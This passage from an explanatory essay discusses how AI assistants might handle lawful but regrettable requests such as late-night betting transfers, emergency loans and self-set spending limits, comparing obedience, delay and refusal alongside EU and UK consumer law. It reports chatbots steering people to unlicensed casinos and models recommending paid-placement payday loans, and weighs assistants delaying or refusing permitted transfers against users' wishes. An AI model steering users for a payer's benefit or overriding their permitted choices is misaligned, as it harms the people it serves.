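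These principles mainly help prevent actions the user never wanted, such as buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day. A bet the user requested is within the agreed scope, and losing the money is a foreseeable result of the request rather than a side effect. A confirmation step based on the 2025 principles would therefore catch the agent's mistakes more often than the user's impulses.

OpenAI also says, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. This is close to what Owens and Law want, except that no client can sue over it. The commitment may also do little for people who use OpenAI's models through another company's product. Newsroom America reports that developers direct their own applications within the boundaries OpenAI sets, so a bookmaker's assistant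 could have different priorities.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. One hard case is a clear, lawful request that the user may well regret.

### Leaving protection to the law

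If assistants did whatever the law allowed, legislators could decide which purchases need a check. This has an advantage over company policy, which a user can avoid by opening another assistant or the betting app. A rule for bookmakers or lenders applies however the customer reaches them. When Germany's Baden-Württemberg banned late-night alcohol sales, no shop lost customers to a more permissive shop next door. Voters can also remove the legislators who made the rule.

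At present, the law on AI agents that buy things is mostly about other problems. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires customers to acknowledge explicitly that they are agreeing to pay, usually by pressing a button. Busch, whose paper is for the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that nobody knows whether an agent may do this for them. If it may not, European law protects the last confirmation step by accident. Busch leans towards letting agents give the acknowledgement, with stronger safeguards where no person checks each purchase. One of these is a "circuit-breaker", which would require fresh confirmation from the user above a certain price or for certain kinds of product. (CERRE's members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among those that supported or contributed to the series, though the views are Busch's own.)

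A price threshold alone would be a poor filter for impulses. With a limit of €500, the circuit-breaker would stop the purchase of a €900 boiler but allow thirty bets of €20, which add up to €600. Requiring confirmation for certain categories, such as gambling, would cover those bets, but it would also interrupt people who bet €5 every Saturday and enjoy it.

Agents could make the right to cancel more useful, too. European traders must now provide an online button for withdrawing from a contract. Busch points out that an agent connected directly to a shop's systems won't encounter the button, and suggests requiring a version that software can use. If customers could cancel with one sentence to an agent, they would have much less reason to put it off.

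EU law is also vague about who pays when an agent exceeds its spending limit. Busch argued in July that the Digital Fairness Act, then in preparation, should deal with the most urgent gaps. He thinks acting too late is now a greater danger than acting too early.

Britain is relying on existing consumer law. Its Competition and Markets Authority published a research paper on AI agents on 9 March 2026. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* (2026) lists manipulative design among the risks identified in that paper. The authority also wrote a guide for businesses, which Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* mentions alongside the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The guide isn't binding, but according to Davey and Derkacz of the law firm Cripps, the regulator won't accept an agent's autonomy or complexity as an excuse.

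Owens and Law write that human agents in the United States have duties that AI agents don't. They note that officials can still use laws against unfair and abusive practices, and laws that require companies to disclose paid endorsements.

These laws mainly cover sellers who mislead people and agents that malfunction, so they give little help to someone whose agent does exactly what they asked. Gambling and credit laws do more, but only for customers of firms that obey them, and chatbots have already directed people to casinos that don't. A law also has to treat many people alike, whereas an assistant could in principle slow down only those who asked it to.

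### Six possible responses

An assistant can do more than obey or refuse. The best response depends on the stakes, whether the user can undo the action, whether the downsides come later than the pleasure, whether the user has already tried to restrict themselves, and how much a check would burden people who don't need one.

| Response | Suits | Does not suit | Burden on someone who needs no check |
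|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Low stakes, or an action that is easy to undo | A request the user earlier asked it to block | None |
| Ask one question | Moderate stakes and an unclear purpose | Requests so frequent that people stop reading | Seconds |
| Offer a way out | Actions taken from habit | A strong craving | One tap |
| Delay | High stakes, no way back and a cost that comes later | Anything urgent | From nothing to a lost day's pay |
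| Honour an earlier limit | Requests that the user foresaw when calm | Events that the user couldn't foresee | None for people who set no limit |
| Refuse | Unlawful requests and attempts to get around self-exclusion | Purchases that only seem unwise | Everything the request was worth |

An invented example shows how much the burden matters. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant to move money into a betting account, and 100 of them will lose £400 each and regret it. The assistant flags 80 of those 100, but also mistakenly flags 90 of the other 900. The detector is fairly good, yet 90 of its 170 flags, more than half, are wrong.

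Assume that a question stops one in ten of the 80, an overnight delay stops half, and a refusal stops all of them. Dividing the losses prevented by the number of people who bear the inconvenience for nothing gives the most that each response can cost them before it does net harm:

| Response | Regretted transfers stopped | Losses prevented | People inconvenienced for nothing | Break-even cost per person |
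|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 8 | £3,200 | 162 | £20 |
| Overnight delay | 40 | £16,000 | 130 | £123 |
| Refusal | 80 | £32,000 | 90 | £356 |

Answering a question takes time worth much less than £20, so it is worth asking even though it seldom works. A night's wait does almost no harm to someone funding Saturday's bet on a Tuesday, but it could cost someone with an emergency far more than £123. Refusal looks good in this example only on the assumption that nobody goes elsewhere.

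In practice, people delayed by an assistant would take the next easiest route, which for a bet is an app on the same phone. The assistant can't impose more friction than that route does. If the app takes 30 seconds, an assistant that refuses to place the bet until morning has mostly added 30 seconds. Small obstacles to switching can matter, since Baugh's borrowers cut back when they would have had to find a new lender, but most bettors already have the app.

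People may also find it hard to leave an assistant that manages much of their lives. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from a forum of British regulators, warns that users could become locked in to one provider. Lock-in would make an exploitative assistant more effective as well as a cautious one. Consumer Reports' idea of portable preferences is a better remedy, provided that spending limits count as preferences and the next assistant has to follow them.

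Choosing among the responses takes several steps, and evidence can settle only some of them:

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Would the user reject this beforehand or regret it later? | Evidence about the user, often thin |
| Would a pause change what they do? | Evidence, mostly from other settings |
| What would the pause cost someone who needs no check? | Evidence about their circumstances |
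| Whose judgement counts if earlier and present wishes conflict? | Values |
| How much inconvenience for many people is worth one person's protection? | Values |
| How far may the assistant look into someone's life to find out? | Values, within the limits of privacy law |

### A transfer at 1:40 in the morning

At 1:40 on a Sunday morning, a man asks his assistant to move £2,000 of his £5,000 savings to his betting account. He has already made two deposits since midnight and has never set a limit.

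Under the obedience view, the assistant sends the money. Anderson and colleagues would want a coach to challenge him, but only if he had opted in. A loyal adviser would tell him how much he has deposited tonight and how much would be left, and then do what he decides. Zohar and colleagues' argument about effort barely applies here, since he would learn nothing from a more difficult transfer. Someone who would leave protection to the law would expect the bookmaker to have its own checks.

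The evidence that he is acting on impulse is fairly good, though circumstantial. He is making a third deposit in one night, from savings, and the consequences come later. But he may work night shifts, or have sold a car and put the money aside for this. He can withdraw the deposit until he bets it, so the assistant can still help after the transfer, until he places the first bet.

The best response is to state the two figures once and offer "send it" and "leave it" as equally easy answers. The figures take him almost no effort to read, but nobody has tested whether they help someone in the middle of a losing night.

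The Mexican loans suggest that a night's wait can change what people do with money, but if the assistant held the money until morning against his wishes, he could open his bank's app instead. More importantly, he never agreed to a hold, and anyone who believes that adults should control their own savings has reason enough to reject one. The assistant could instead ask him on Sunday afternoon whether he would like late-night transfers to wait until breakfast in future. Judging by the Finnish trial of deposit limits, the offer may not reduce his losses much, but he would make the decision himself, when nothing is at stake.

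### A loan for a broken car

A woman's car breaks down on Thursday evening. The garage can fix it overnight for £400. Without the car, she will miss Friday's shift and lose £100 in pay. She asks her assistant to get her a loan that night.

Judged only by its timing, this resembles the transfer, because the money comes now and the cost comes later. A rule that delayed all borrowing would catch both. If a default would cost her £600 in charges and damaged credit, and a ten-hour wait raised her chance of repaying by 5.6 percentage points, as in Mexico, the wait would be worth

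0.056 × £600 ≈ £34

That is about a third of the pay she would lose. The effect may well be smaller for her, because she is unlikely to change her mind about a repair overnight.

Nearly every position favours speed here, and obedience plainly does. The user would probably endorse the loan on reflection, since she needs the car to earn the money to repay it. Filling in the application form would not make her wiser or prouder. British law also requires a check that she can afford to repay, but this can take seconds.

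Loyalty to the user matters most in this case. The models in the Washington and Princeton study recommended payday loans when someone paid for the placement, and a person in a hurry is unlikely to compare offers. An assistant that worked for her would first ask whether the garage takes instalments, then look for cheaper credit and show her the total cost of repaying on time and a month late. It can do all this in the time she would have spent filling in one lender's form. The one useful question to ask her is how she plans to repay. If she already has two such loans, the evidence on repeat borrowing suggests a third is more likely to make things worse, and the assistant should tell her so. Whether she borrows anyway is up to her, which is a value judgement.

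### A limit set last month

A month ago, a user told an assistant not to let them spend more than £200 a month on clothes. It is now the 20th, they have spent £190 this month, and they want a £120 coat. They ask the assistant to raise the limit to £500.

When a user has set a limit in advance, the assistant has a record of what they wanted when calm, so it doesn't have to guess or know anything about their sleep or mood. Honouring the limit is also much less paternalistic than other ways of slowing someone down, since the restriction was the user's own idea. Those who think an assistant should be obedient can accept it as following an instruction, and those who think it should be loyal can accept it as keeping a promise to a client. Even Gul and Pesendorfer's standard allows it, because the user chose the limit.

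People set limits without knowing what will happen. Someone who set a £200 spending limit last month may since have had their coat stolen or received a pay rise, or the figure may have been silly to begin with. A limit that nobody can change binds them to what they knew when they set it. The sensible compromise is to let users lower a limit at once but raise it only after a wait, such as a day. In the present-bias model, the wait makes raising the limit a decision about tomorrow, so someone who can see that a new coat is a bad buy will leave the limit alone. A naive user might still raise it "just in case" and then give in. The wait also fails if the craving lasts longer than a day.

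The evidence that such limits help is weaker than the argument for them. Many gamblers in the Finnish trial raised or removed their limits despite a week's wait. The user can also buy the coat on the shop's own website, so the limit restricts only purchases made through the assistant unless the user's bank enforces it too.

Models may differ in how they handle this conflict. Ellis and Huang found that Claude was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow people's written instructions when these conflicted with their past choices. If that carries over from lotteries to shopping, Claude would give more weight than GPT-5.4 to the £200 limit, and less to the user's history of exceeding such limits. Someone choosing an assistant to help them save would want to know about this difference.

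The hardest case is a user who set a limit without saying how it could be changed. Making them wait a day to raise it adds a condition they never accepted, but raising it immediately makes the limit almost pointless. No experiment can determine which rule the user intended. The developer can avoid the problem by having the assistant ask, when someone sets a limit, how long an increase should take and what should count as an exception.
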